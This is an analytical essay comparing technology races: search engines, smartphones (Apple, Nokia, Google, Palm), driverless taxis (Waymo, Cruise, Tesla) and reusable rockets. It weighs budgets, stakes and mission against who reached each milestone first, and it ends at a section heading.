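At the start, Microsoft had far more to spend than Google. Google's *Form S-1* (2004) shows a research budget of $91 million for 2003, when Microsoft's was more than $4 billion, though most of that went on other products. Microsoft offered about $45 billion for Yahoo in 2008, but Yahoo refused. Microsoft relaunched its search engine as Bing in June 2009, and Yahoo began using Bing's results the next year. The division that ran Bing and Microsoft's other online services lost about $2.5 billion in the year to June 2011 alone.

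| Approximate share of US searches | May 2009 | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 65% | 66% |
| Yahoo | 20% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 8% | 15% |

Most of Microsoft's gain matched Yahoo's loss, and by then Yahoo was showing Bing's results. Worldwide, Bing still had only about 4% of searches in 2025, two years after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to it.

A leading search engine learns from its users' clicks and attracts more advertisers, so its lead tends to grow. Google also defended its lead by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine, and these payments reached $26 billion in 2021. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through such payments. Google, like Microsoft, had become rich, so Bing's failure is not a case of a rich firm losing to a poor one.

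Several start-ups whose survival depended on search also failed against Google. Cuil, whose founders included former Google engineers, raised about $33 million and opened in July 2008, claiming to have indexed 120 billion pages, more than any rival. Its results were poor, and it closed in 2010. Blekko raised more than $50 million and sold its technology to IBM in 2015. Neeva, led by Google's former head of advertising, raised about $77 million and closed its search engine in 2023. All three had more money than Google had when it displaced AltaVista with about $26 million.

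## Smartphones: Nokia, BlackBerry, Microsoft, Apple and Google

A smartphone is a mobile phone that is also a small computer. The race to make a good one took more than a decade and had at least three milestones.

| Milestone | First firm | Type of contender |
|---|---|---|
| A phone that ran applications | IBM, with the Simon in 1994 | Diversifying entrant |
| A line of smartphones that sold in the tens of millions | Nokia, by 2006 | Large incumbent |
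| A touchscreen phone with a full web browser, the design that later phones followed | Apple, with the iPhone in 2007 | Diversifying entrant |

IBM sold the Simon through the phone company BellSouth. It had a touchscreen and could send emails and faxes, but it cost $899 and had a talk time of less than 30 minutes, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM/BellSouth Simon Personal Communicator*. In Fast Company's *This company invented the first smartphone* (2024), a journalist who reviewed the Simon in 1994 recalls that it was sluggish and that he had to turn it sideways to type. Smith (2018) puts its sales at about 50,000 in six months. IBM never released a successor.

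The Finnish company Nokia was the world's largest phone maker and sold about 39 million smartphones in 2006. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, led in mobile email but was much smaller. Channel Daily News (2007) reported that RIM shipped about 6.4 million devices in the year to March 2007.

The iPhone was first only in combining a full web browser, a screen that responded to several fingers at once and a computer's operating system in one phone. LG's Prada, a touchscreen phone, reached shops a few weeks earlier, and Nokia's N95 could already browse the full web, though without a touchscreen.

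### What each firm spent

Apple had a much smaller research budget than Nokia or Microsoft, which sold an operating system for other companies' phones.

| | Research and development, 2005 | Research and development, 2006 | Share of 2006 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $6.1 billion | about $6.6 billion | 15% |
| Nokia | about $4.8 billion | about $4.9 billion | 9% |
| Apple | $534 million | $712 million | 4% |
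| RIM | about $160 million | about $240 million | 8% |

Apple's figures come from the accounts it published at the time (Apple 2006). Nokia's figures come from its 2005 accounts and from Nokia (2008), and were converted from euros at each year's average exchange rate. The companies' financial years end in different months.

Much of this money was not spent on phones. Microsoft spent most of its budget on other software, and Nokia also made network equipment. Slides from Nokia (2006) put research on devices at 8% of device sales in 2005, which works out at roughly $2.7 billion.

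The iPhone project cost far less than Nokia's phone research. *The Untold Story* (Vogelstein, 2008) reported an anonymous insider's estimate of roughly $150 million. *And Then Steve Said, 'Let There Be an iPhone'* (Vogelstein, 2013) cited an anonymous senior executive who believed the cost was higher. Asymco's *Apple's R&D Efficiency* (2010) treated the $150 million figure as a rumor. Even if the project cost $300 million, Nokia was spending that much on phone research about every six weeks.

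The estimate probably excludes a lot of work Apple had already paid for. The iPhone ran a version of OS X, the Mac's operating system, which Apple's engineers cut to about a tenth of its usual size. Other Apple engineers had been building touchscreen prototypes for a tablet since 2003. A start-up with $150 million would have started with neither, so the project's low cost does not mean a poor firm could have built an iPhone.

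### What Apple stood to lose

Apple was a diversifying entrant in the phone market. It had never made a phone, and it held more than $10 billion in cash in late 2006 (Apple, 2006). However, the iPhone also replaced the music player, and Apple was the leading incumbent in that market.

The iPod accounted for 16% of Apple's revenue in 2004. According to Apple's quarterly summaries, it brought in $7.7 billion in the year to September 2006, or 40% of revenue. Songs, accessories and other music products, which Apple listed separately, raised music's share to about half.

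People in the industry could see that phones threatened the iPod well before the iPhone came out. In May 2005 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told a German newspaper that the iPod's success would not last, because people would listen to music on their phones instead. Apple had already agreed in 2004 to put its music software on a Motorola phone. That phone, the ROKR, held only 100 songs and sold poorly.

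Most evidence about what Apple's executives thought is retrospective. Art Levinson, a member of Apple's board, later told Steve Jobs's biographer that Jobs, the chief executive, had warned the board that phones could make the iPod unnecessary. Vogelstein's two articles differ on how eager Jobs was. In the 2008 article, Jobs starts thinking about a phone in 2002 and knows he will need one to protect the iPod. In the 2013 article, his colleagues have to talk him into it, because slow networks and the phone companies' tight control made the project look suicidal.

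Evidence of Apple's commitment is stronger. In April 2007, before the iPhone went on sale, Apple announced a four-month delay to its next Mac operating system because it had moved engineers to the phone. Scott Forstall, who ran the iPhone's software, testified in a 2012 trial that Jobs had let him recruit anyone in the company. He told recruits they would have to give up nights and weekends, but did not tell them what the project was.

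Apple's behavior fits pre-emption, as well as the experimental finding that dominant firms respond most strongly when they expect their product to become obsolete.

Apple could have survived the iPhone's failure, though, since its cash would have covered the project's estimated cost more than sixty times. In an interview excerpted by MacSurfer, Andy Grignon, a senior engineer on the project, did recall hearing that the company's whole future rested on it. According to Vogelstein, failure would have left Apple without another big product for a long time, and its best engineers might have quit. That would have been a serious setback, but Tesla risked much more on its Roadster.

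### Google's fear of losing phone users

Google bought Android, a small start-up developing phone software, in July 2005 for a reported $50 million. Google earned nearly all its money from advertising, much of it beside search results. If another company controlled the software on phones, it could send users' searches to a different search engine.

Google had recognized the danger by then. In its 2004 prospectus, it warned that people were starting to go online with devices other than personal computers and might not use Google's search on them. Prospectuses list many risks that never materialize, but Google gave this warning before it bought Android. In 2012 Eric Schmidt, who was chief executive at the time of the purchase, testified in Oracle's lawsuit against Google that the company had been very worried that Microsoft's mobile strategy would succeed.

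By 2010, a Google executive was presenting Android as protection against a future controlled by one man and one company, clearly meaning Jobs and Apple. But Apple had no phone when Google bought Android. Google did fear losing its users, but the rival it said it feared changed as its competition changed.

Microsoft was a weaker rival than Google expected. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said in April 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of gaining a significant market share. Microsoft did not release a new phone operating system designed for finger input until late 2010. It had the largest research budget of these firms, but phones brought in only a tiny part of its revenue.

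Google did not reach the third milestone first either. Its engineers had been preparing a phone with a keyboard but prioritized a touchscreen model after seeing the iPhone. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Google gave the software to phone makers for free, which it could afford because it earned its money from advertising. By 2013 Android's share of the smartphone market was close to 80%, so Google was first if the milestone is scale.

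### General Magic and Palm

General Magic had a clear mission and depended entirely on its product, but it was too early. In 1989, while working at Apple, co-founder Marc Porat had sketched a pocket computer that was also a phone. The company became independent in 1990. Apple, Sony, Motorola and AT&T backed it, and its initial public offering in 1995 raised about $96 million. Sony's Magic Link, the first device to use General Magic's software, came out in 1994 and sold only a few thousand units.

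General Magic had money and some of Silicon Valley's best engineers, but it lacked fast enough chips, a good wireless data network and customers who already used email. It also designed its service around a private AT&T network just as the web was becoming popular. Its partners included competitors with different plans, so no single firm controlled both the device and the network. The company closed in 2002. Two of its former engineers did better at richer companies. Tony Fadell helped lead the iPhone project, and Andy Rubin co-founded Android.

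Palm came closer. It had made popular pocket organizers since 1996, and in 2003 it bought Handspring, whose Treo 600 combined an organizer, a phone and email. Vogelstein writes that the Treo's popularity proved people wanted such a device and raised the standard Apple had to meet.

Palm spent about $140 million on research in the year to May 2006, almost as much as the iPhone reportedly cost to develop in total. But it lacked a modern operating system and control over its own software. Palm had spun off its software business in 2003, and the new company's planned replacement for the aging Palm system never reached a phone. Palm later hired Jon Rubinstein, a former head of hardware at Apple, and released a well-reviewed touchscreen phone with new software in 2009. By then it was running short of money, and Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2010.

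Palm needed a good smartphone far more than Apple did, and it had a working product four years earlier. A stakes rule based only on survival would have predicted the wrong company.

### Why Nokia fell behind

Nokia's decline began from a very strong position. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, compiled these shares of worldwide smartphone sales:

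| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| RIM | 10% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Samsung | Too small to list | 4% | 4% | 8% |

RIM doubled its share after the iPhone appeared, so keyboard phones did not become obsolete immediately. Nokia also had time to respond, and it understood the threat. Its staff analyzed the iPhone the day after Apple unveiled it, in a presentation that became public in 2025. PhoneArena's *Leaked presentation reveals what Nokia thought about the iPhone in 2007* quotes their view that the phone's interface "may change the standards" for the whole market. The staff also recognized Apple's unusual control over phone companies, according to Slashdot's *Nokia's Day-After iPhone Analysis Proved Eerily Accurate*. But they doubted that many people would accept the price or the on-screen keyboard.

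To find out why Nokia still failed, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014 with its top managers, middle managers and engineers, as well as outside experts. They asked people at different levels about the same events, and compared their answers with internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books.

They concluded that fear had stopped managers from telling one another the truth:

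1. Top managers were afraid of competitors and investors, so they demanded touchscreen phones quickly.
2. Middle managers were afraid of their bosses and colleagues. Many promised whatever the top managers wanted and kept quiet about delays. One recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart to make progress look better.
3. Top managers, none of whom was a software expert, believed the reports. They kept ordering new phones when the operating system needed years of work.

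Nokia's first touchscreen phone, the 5800 of 2008, sold well but came out about a year and a half late. A top manager called the N97, Nokia's 2009 answer to the iPhone, a "total fiasco" in quality.

The interviewees already knew that Nokia had lost, which is a problem for any such study. Middle managers had reason to blame frightening bosses, and top managers had reason to say their staff had misled them. One top manager remembered being shocked in autumn 2005 to learn that the iPhone would use Apple's own operating system. But in Vogelstein's account, Apple did not begin rewriting OS X for the phone until early 2006, so the manager may have misremembered the date or what he knew.

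To check their conclusions, Vuori and Huy showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers. Only 37 replied, 34 of them supportively, and managers who recognized the story may have been more likely to reply. Some of the evidence dates from the period itself, including a 2007 newspaper report that fear was driving Nokia's staff to join unions.

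A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison company. Apple's engineers were frightened too. Grignon remembered Jobs telling the team during rehearsals for the iPhone's launch, "If we fail, it will be because of you." Vuori and Huy acknowledge the similarity and suggest that Jobs knew the technology too well for his staff to mislead him. If so, the decisive difference may have been the leaders' technical knowledge.

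Others put more weight on Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system. The University of Salford (2017), for example, blames Nokia for holding on to Symbian and then choosing Microsoft's software when most of the industry moved to Android. Symbian's design was old, and engineers kept adding patches for individual phones until it became very hard to maintain. Even a fearless company would have needed several years to replace it, whereas Apple already had OS X to build on.

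*Who Killed Nokia?*, by Huy and Vuori in INSEAD Knowledge, rejects the explanation that Nokia was technically inferior, but their interviews partly support it. Nokia's software was worse, and fear better explains why the company took so long to admit this than why the software was bad. One top manager said he could not criticize Symbian in public because he was afraid of hurting its sales, which is a direct example of the replacement effect.

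Nokia's reorganizations are another possible cause of its software delays. The company carried out major ones in 2004 and 2008 and made smaller changes every year, and some employees had to reapply for their own jobs. Vuori and Huy treat the reorganizations as a source of fear, but they could also have delayed the software by breaking up teams, and the interviews cannot separate the two effects.

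Samsung adopted Android and later became the largest smartphone maker, which suggests that a phone maker did not have to solve the software problem itself. Nokia's top managers disliked the idea of adopting Android because it would have left Nokia selling only hardware. Android also did not guarantee success, since HTC and LG used it and eventually declined.

### How much one project received

Nokia spread its large budget across many phones. A senior manager told Vuori and Huy that the company ran 40 to 50 product programs a year. If Nokia had divided its $2.7 billion equally among them, each would have received about $60 million. The iPhone, at $150 million over two and a half years, also cost about $60 million a year. The comparison is rough because Nokia's budget also covered research that its phones shared, but it suggests that Apple could match Nokia's spending on any one phone.

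Concentrating on one phone also changed who could make decisions. According to one manager, Nokia's chief executive raised touchscreens at every executive meeting. But five product units kept asking the software engineers for changes to suit their own phones. At Apple, about 200 engineers worked on one phone, and Jobs could delay other products to help them.

Jobs also obtained control that phone companies rarely gave manufacturers. Verizon turned him down, but Cingular, which later became part of AT&T, let Apple decide the iPhone's design, manufacturing and marketing in return for five years of exclusive rights. Jobs could bargain hard because Apple made the iPod and could afford to buy network capacity and sell phone service itself. A start-up with an equally good design would probably have had to accept worse terms.

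A forecaster in 2005 would have chosen Microsoft or Nokia based on total budgets, and Palm or RIM based on survival stakes. Apple was rich enough to pay for the project, had half its revenue under threat, and gave one team its best engineers and the authority to use them. That combination explains Apple's success better than total wealth does, although General Magic had also concentrated on one idea and failed because the technology wasn't ready.

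This would have been hard to use in a forecast, because Apple hid the project. Even the companies that supplied the iPhone's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips thought they were making parts for a new iPod.

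## Driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and the others

The race to build driverless cars offers unusually good evidence about stakes, because several of the companies' leaders said publicly what would happen if they lost. The companies also announced their plans years ahead, unlike Apple, which built the iPhone in secret.

Companies can test self-driving cars for years with a person ready to take over, so the milestone here is a taxi service that carries paying members of the public with no driver or safety attendant in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached it first.

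| Contender | Work began | Reached the milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google's own project until 2016) | January 2009 | October 2020, near Phoenix | Almost 12 years |
| Cruise (GM's from 2016) | 2013 | June 2022, San Francisco | About 9 years |
| Baidu, the Chinese search company | About 2013 | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | About 9 years |
| Tesla | About 2016 | January 2026, Austin | About 9 years |
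| Zoox (Amazon's from 2020) | 2014 | Not with its Las Vegas launch in September 2025, when rides were free | |

The dates for Waymo and Baidu come from their announcements, and the date for Cruise comes from the permit that California's utilities commission issued that month. Some contenders had earlier services that did not quite qualify. Waymo began charging for rides in December 2018 with a driver at the wheel, and Baidu began charging in May 2021 with an attendant in the passenger seat. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, but ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* reports that the company had only moved its supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat.

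Tesla gave its first rides without a supervisor in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Shortly afterwards, it still had only one unsupervised car, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car*. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors.

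Google was the first company to start and to reach the frontier, although it took longer than the companies that followed. The question is therefore largely why it began so early.

### From desert races to Google

In 2000 the US Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, responded by offering prizes for driverless vehicles.

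- In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best of them covered a little over seven miles.
- In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won $2 million.
- In November 2007, the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and share the streets of a disused air base with other cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon University won.

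Google started its project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It also hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team. Google's founders asked the group to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and the group did so by late 2010.

GM had looked better placed than Google. It had sponsored Carnegie Mellon's winning car, a Chevrolet Tahoe, and in January 2008 its head of research predicted driverless cars on the road by about 2018. But GM went bankrupt in 2009, and in 2016 it had to buy Cruise, a start-up, to re-enter the field. As with the EV1, GM had paid for early work that later helped a newcomer.

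### Two ways to build a driver

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after 400 billionths of a second, it has traveled 120 meters there and back, so the object is 60 meters away. Millions of these measurements a second produce a three-dimensional picture of the street, even in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, which are less affected by rain and fog, and it directly measures how fast an object is approaching. The cars need cameras to see colors and writing, such as traffic lights and signs.

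Before opening in a city, Waymo makes a detailed map of its lanes, curbs and signals. The car then repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It matches its lidar readings to the map to work out its position to within a few centimeters.
2. It combines the sensors' readings to find and identify people, vehicles and other objects.
3. It predicts several paths that each of them might take.
4. It chooses a route, speed and steering angle that should be safe for all the likely ones.

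Because the sensors overlap, the car can still use the others when one fails. The drawbacks are the price of the equipment and the work of mapping each city.

Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its software is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Tesla trains it on video from customers' cars to turn camera images fairly directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Such a car is cheaper and can in principle drive on unmapped streets. But it has to estimate distances from images, which is harder in glare or darkness, and engineers may struggle to find out why the network made a particular mistake.

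Waymo, Cruise and Baidu all relied on lidar and reached the milestone at least three years before Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in April 2019 that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed." Tesla's choice of cameras made commercial sense because it was selling cars to the public. A good lidar cost tens of thousands of dollars when the race began, so Tesla could only put a camera system in every car. The two designs have become more alike, since Waymo now uses learned models for much of its driving and Tesla keeps its taxis within set areas.

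### What the money bought

Google kept its early spending secret until it came out in Waymo's lawsuit accusing Uber of using stolen designs. A Google finance employee testified that the company spent $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015. The figures for Uber and Apple are press estimates from *The Information* and the *New York Times*. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) is the source for Waymo's latest funding.

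| Programme | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, then Waymo | $1.1 billion in 2009–15, about $11 billion in funding rounds in 2020–24, and $16 billion plus a $5 billion loan in 2026 | First to the milestone |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from GM, plus money from Honda, Microsoft and others | Second, but GM ended the taxi service in December 2024 |
| Apple | More than $10 billion | Apple gave up in February 2024 without ever showing a car |
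| Argo AI | About $3.6 billion in commitments from Ford and Volkswagen | The owners closed it in October 2022 |
| Uber's unit | About $2.5 billion | Uber gave it to the start-up Aurora in a deal at the end of 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora |
| Zoox | About $1 billion from investors, then Amazon's money | Free rides for the public in 2025 |
| Tesla | Not published separately; all its research cost $4.5 billion in 2024 | Reached the milestone in 2026 |

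Four of these programmes, with roughly $26 billion between them, no longer exist in their original form. Of the four, only Cruise had reached the milestone. Apple is especially useful to compare with Google because both companies came from other industries and had more cash than they could easily use. Apple began its car project around 2014 and repeatedly switched between plans for a fully driverless car and a more ordinary electric one. A forecaster who ranked the contenders by wealth would have placed Apple at or near the top.

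Google's early spending averaged about $160 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of GM's research budget in 2007. The project needed an owner willing to keep paying for more than a decade with almost no revenue, and several richer programmes lacked one. In May 2022 Argo had cars driving in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, although only its employees could ride in them. Its owners, which included Ford, closed it five months later. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off and that Ford did not need to create the technology itself.

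Start-ups with little other business did no better. Drive.ai raised about $77 million before Apple bought it in 2019. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 after it ran short of money, Cruise bought Voyage in 2021, and Ghost Autonomy closed in 2024 after raising about $220 million. Pony.ai, a Chinese start-up, survived, ran driverless taxis and went public, but no start-up that stayed independent came close to being first.

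### Who needed to win

In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told Bloomberg that developing a driverless car was "basically existential for us." Drivers received most of what passengers paid, so a rival without drivers could charge far less. Uber had hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center in 2015, and it began carrying passengers in test cars in Pittsburgh within weeks of the interview.

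Musk made similar claims for Tesla. In May 2019, when the company was worth about $40 billion, he told investors that driverless technology would make it worth $500 billion. The month before, he had predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. He made his most extreme statement in June 2022, after Waymo had reached the milestone but well before Tesla did, when he said that solving the problem was the difference between Tesla "being worth a lot of money or worth basically zero."

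Those words may overstate how much Tesla's survival depended on driverless technology. Nearly all its revenue in 2019 came from selling cars and related products, and it could have carried on as a carmaker. Its share price depended on the technology more than its survival did.

GM had a large business to fall back on, though it told investors in 2021 that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Ford, Volkswagen, Baidu, Amazon and Apple could also survive without driverless cars.

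Alphabet could do without Waymo's revenue. In 2019, the year before the milestone, the division containing Waymo and Alphabet's other experimental businesses brought in about 0.4% of the company's revenue. Hong reports that the share was only 0.29% in the third quarter of 2026. The division lost $2.05 billion that quarter, which Alphabet could easily cover from its total operating profit of $40.6 billion.

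This result counts against the view that stakes decide races. Alphabet won, though its survival hardly depended on driverless cars. Uber, which had called the technology existential, gave up before the end of 2020, and Tesla, whose leader had promised a million robotaxis, came more than five years late.

Uber's case also shows that leaders can be wrong about what survival requires. Uber sold its self-driving unit after the pandemic had sharply reduced its ridership, then arranged to sell rides in other companies' driverless cars. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) reports that Uber's app is still the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's plan to take bookings itself from 2028 suggests that Kalanick's fear had some basis, but Uber has already lasted a decade longer than he implied it might.

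A defender of the stakes rule can reply that Waymo's engineers had a mission even if Alphabet's survival was not at risk. Thrun had lost a close friend in a car accident at 18 and often said he wanted to save lives. When he revealed the project in October 2010, ten years before Waymo reached the milestone, he wrote that it aimed to prevent accidents, free up people's time and cut carbon emissions.

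The mission may have helped Google recruit its staff, but it is a weaker explanation because some of them left anyway. Google gave them bonuses tied to the project's estimated value, and Bloomberg reported in 2017 that some quit because the payouts had made them so rich that they no longer needed the job. Urmson left in 2016 and co-founded Aurora. Anthony Levandowski, another early leader, received about $120 million and started a company that Uber bought within months.

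The other part of the reply is that Google could wait for a return on its money. Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled more than half of the shareholders' votes and were interested in the project themselves, so impatient investors could not stop it. This explanation is persuasive, but the ability to wait is closer to a resource than to a stake, because it depended on having a very profitable business elsewhere.

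Google's low stake may even have helped it. In 2013 it let employees try a system that drove on highways while they were supposed to supervise it. Some of them texted, put on makeup or fell asleep. Google concluded that partly automated cars were dangerous and decided to develop only fully driverless ones. A company that needed revenue would have found it harder to abandon a product that was nearly ready to sell. Tesla introduced such a system in 2015 and has been improving it since. The system brought in money and a lot of driving data, but for years Tesla's engineers had to serve customers who were still at the wheel.

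### The accident that stopped Cruise

By the autumn of 2023 Cruise was close behind Waymo and expanding faster. It had about 400 driverless cars and was operating in or preparing to enter more than a dozen cities. In August, California had allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. After a Cruise car then collided with a fire engine, the state asked the company to halve its fleet there.

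On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its normal procedure of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might have survived the second, but the way it dealt with the authorities did more damage. Its first statements to the press left out the dragging. Employees played officials a video of the accident but did not point out what happened after the car stopped, and poor internet connections sometimes kept the officials from seeing the video clearly. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to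 deceive the regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. GM kept the company going for another year, then stopped paying for the taxi service, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

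Haste probably contributed to this outcome. The *New York Times* reported that employees thought Vogt had put speed ahead of safety, and that remote staff had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Haste lost Cruise the chance to compete at scale, but not first place, since Waymo had reached the milestone 20 months before Cruise did. GM's low stake also mattered, because a company with no other business would have had a strong reason to try again.

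Uber is a second example. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking and had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. After the crash, it stopped testing on public roads for nine months and never regained its former pace.

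Two accidents are too few to show how quickly a contender can safely advance, but both involved firms that were trying to catch up, which is when firms are most tempted to cut corners. Waymo has also had accidents and recalls, and in 2026 it took its cars off freeways for more than two months, but it kept its permits and continued to expand. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a period that includes Cruise's collapse.

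### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026, according to Hong. Counts vary slightly depending on what qualifies as a city and as open. At the start of September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. Some of those services first admitted people gradually from a list. San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio opened to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

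The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) that Tesla was running robotaxis without safety monitors in seven cities after adding Fort Worth on November 2. All seven are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. The fleets can be compared by distance covered, using Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), and by registrations in Texas, using IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

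| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| US cities with driverless rides | 15 | 7 |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) |
| Driverless miles a week in Austin | 406,000 (average, April to June) | 438,000 (week to October 18) |
| Driverless vehicles on the Texas register, November | 1,321 | 1,507 |

Musk said of the Austin mileage that the race "was never a real contest." As Lambert points out, he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in a single city. The registration figures also don't show how many cars are in service, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced count that put Tesla's whole fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles, fewer than it had registered in Texas alone. About half of its Texas registrations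 are Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals.

Waymo said in February that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week nationally. By September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove 48% of their California miles that quarter with no passenger aboard, and received help from remote staff about once every 200 miles. Cruise's cars seem to have received help far more often in 2023, if the two companies counted it the same way.

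Waymo has extensive safety evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Waymo's cars | Estimate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 |
| With a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |

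Waymo chose the methods, and its estimate for human drivers excludes freeways. The estimate also adds injury crashes that probably went unreported to the police, but makes no such adjustment for serious ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own comparison using 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, but it did not open to the public there until 2025, so that result probably rests on few miles. David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

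Much less is known about Tesla. EVXL counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, mostly with monitors aboard. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California cars had one collision every 166,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The two rates come from different cities and reporting systems, and Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes. In July, Tesla told investors that its unsupervised cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Since then, Cybercabs have had eight crashes in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

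In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, without saying whether that included miles with a supervisor. Even 10 million driverless miles would be too few to judge how often the worst accidents happen. Waymo's estimates imply that human drivers would have about two crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have roughly a one in eight chance of having none.

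## Orbital rockets: SpaceX, Blue Origin and Boeing

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, and Elon Musk started SpaceX in 2002. Both wanted cheap, reusable rockets so that people could one day live in space, and neither had an old product to protect. But Bezos was far richer. Forbes put his fortune at about $8 billion in 2008, whereas Musk had funded SpaceX from the about $180 million he made when PayPal was sold. The race therefore helps separate the effect of money from that of mission. Boeing, an incumbent, had bigger government contracts than either company.

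| Milestone | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching orbit | September 2008 | January 2025 | Decades earlier, through companies it later bought |
| Landing an orbital booster | December 2015 | November 2025 | Never |
| Flying a landed booster again | March 2017 | 2026 | Never |
| Carrying astronauts to the space station | May 2020 | Never | June 2024 |

SpaceX was the first to make a powered landing of an orbital rocket's booster, the large first stage that gives the initial push, and the first to carry astronauts in a privately developed spacecraft. Those two achievements were the frontier in this race. Reaching orbit was not new in 2008, even for a private company, since Orbital Sciences had done it in 1990. Boeing has launched satellites since 2006 through United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture with Lockheed Martin that discards its boosters.

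### Two landings in 2015

Blue Origin landed a rocket four weeks before SpaceX did, but Blue Origin's rocket was suborbital. On November 23, 2015, its New Shepard flew about 100 kilometers straight up and came back down. Lifting a kilogram that high takes just under 1 million joules of energy. To stay in orbit, the same kilogram must also move sideways at about 7.8 kilometers per second, which takes another 30 million joules.

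A booster provides only part of the speed needed to reach orbit and does not enter orbit itself. Even so, SpaceX's booster was traveling at roughly 6,000 kilometers an hour when it released the upper stage on December 21, and it then had to turn around and fly back to Florida. Blue Origin did not land a booster from an orbital launch until ten years later.

### Bezos had more money but spent it slowly

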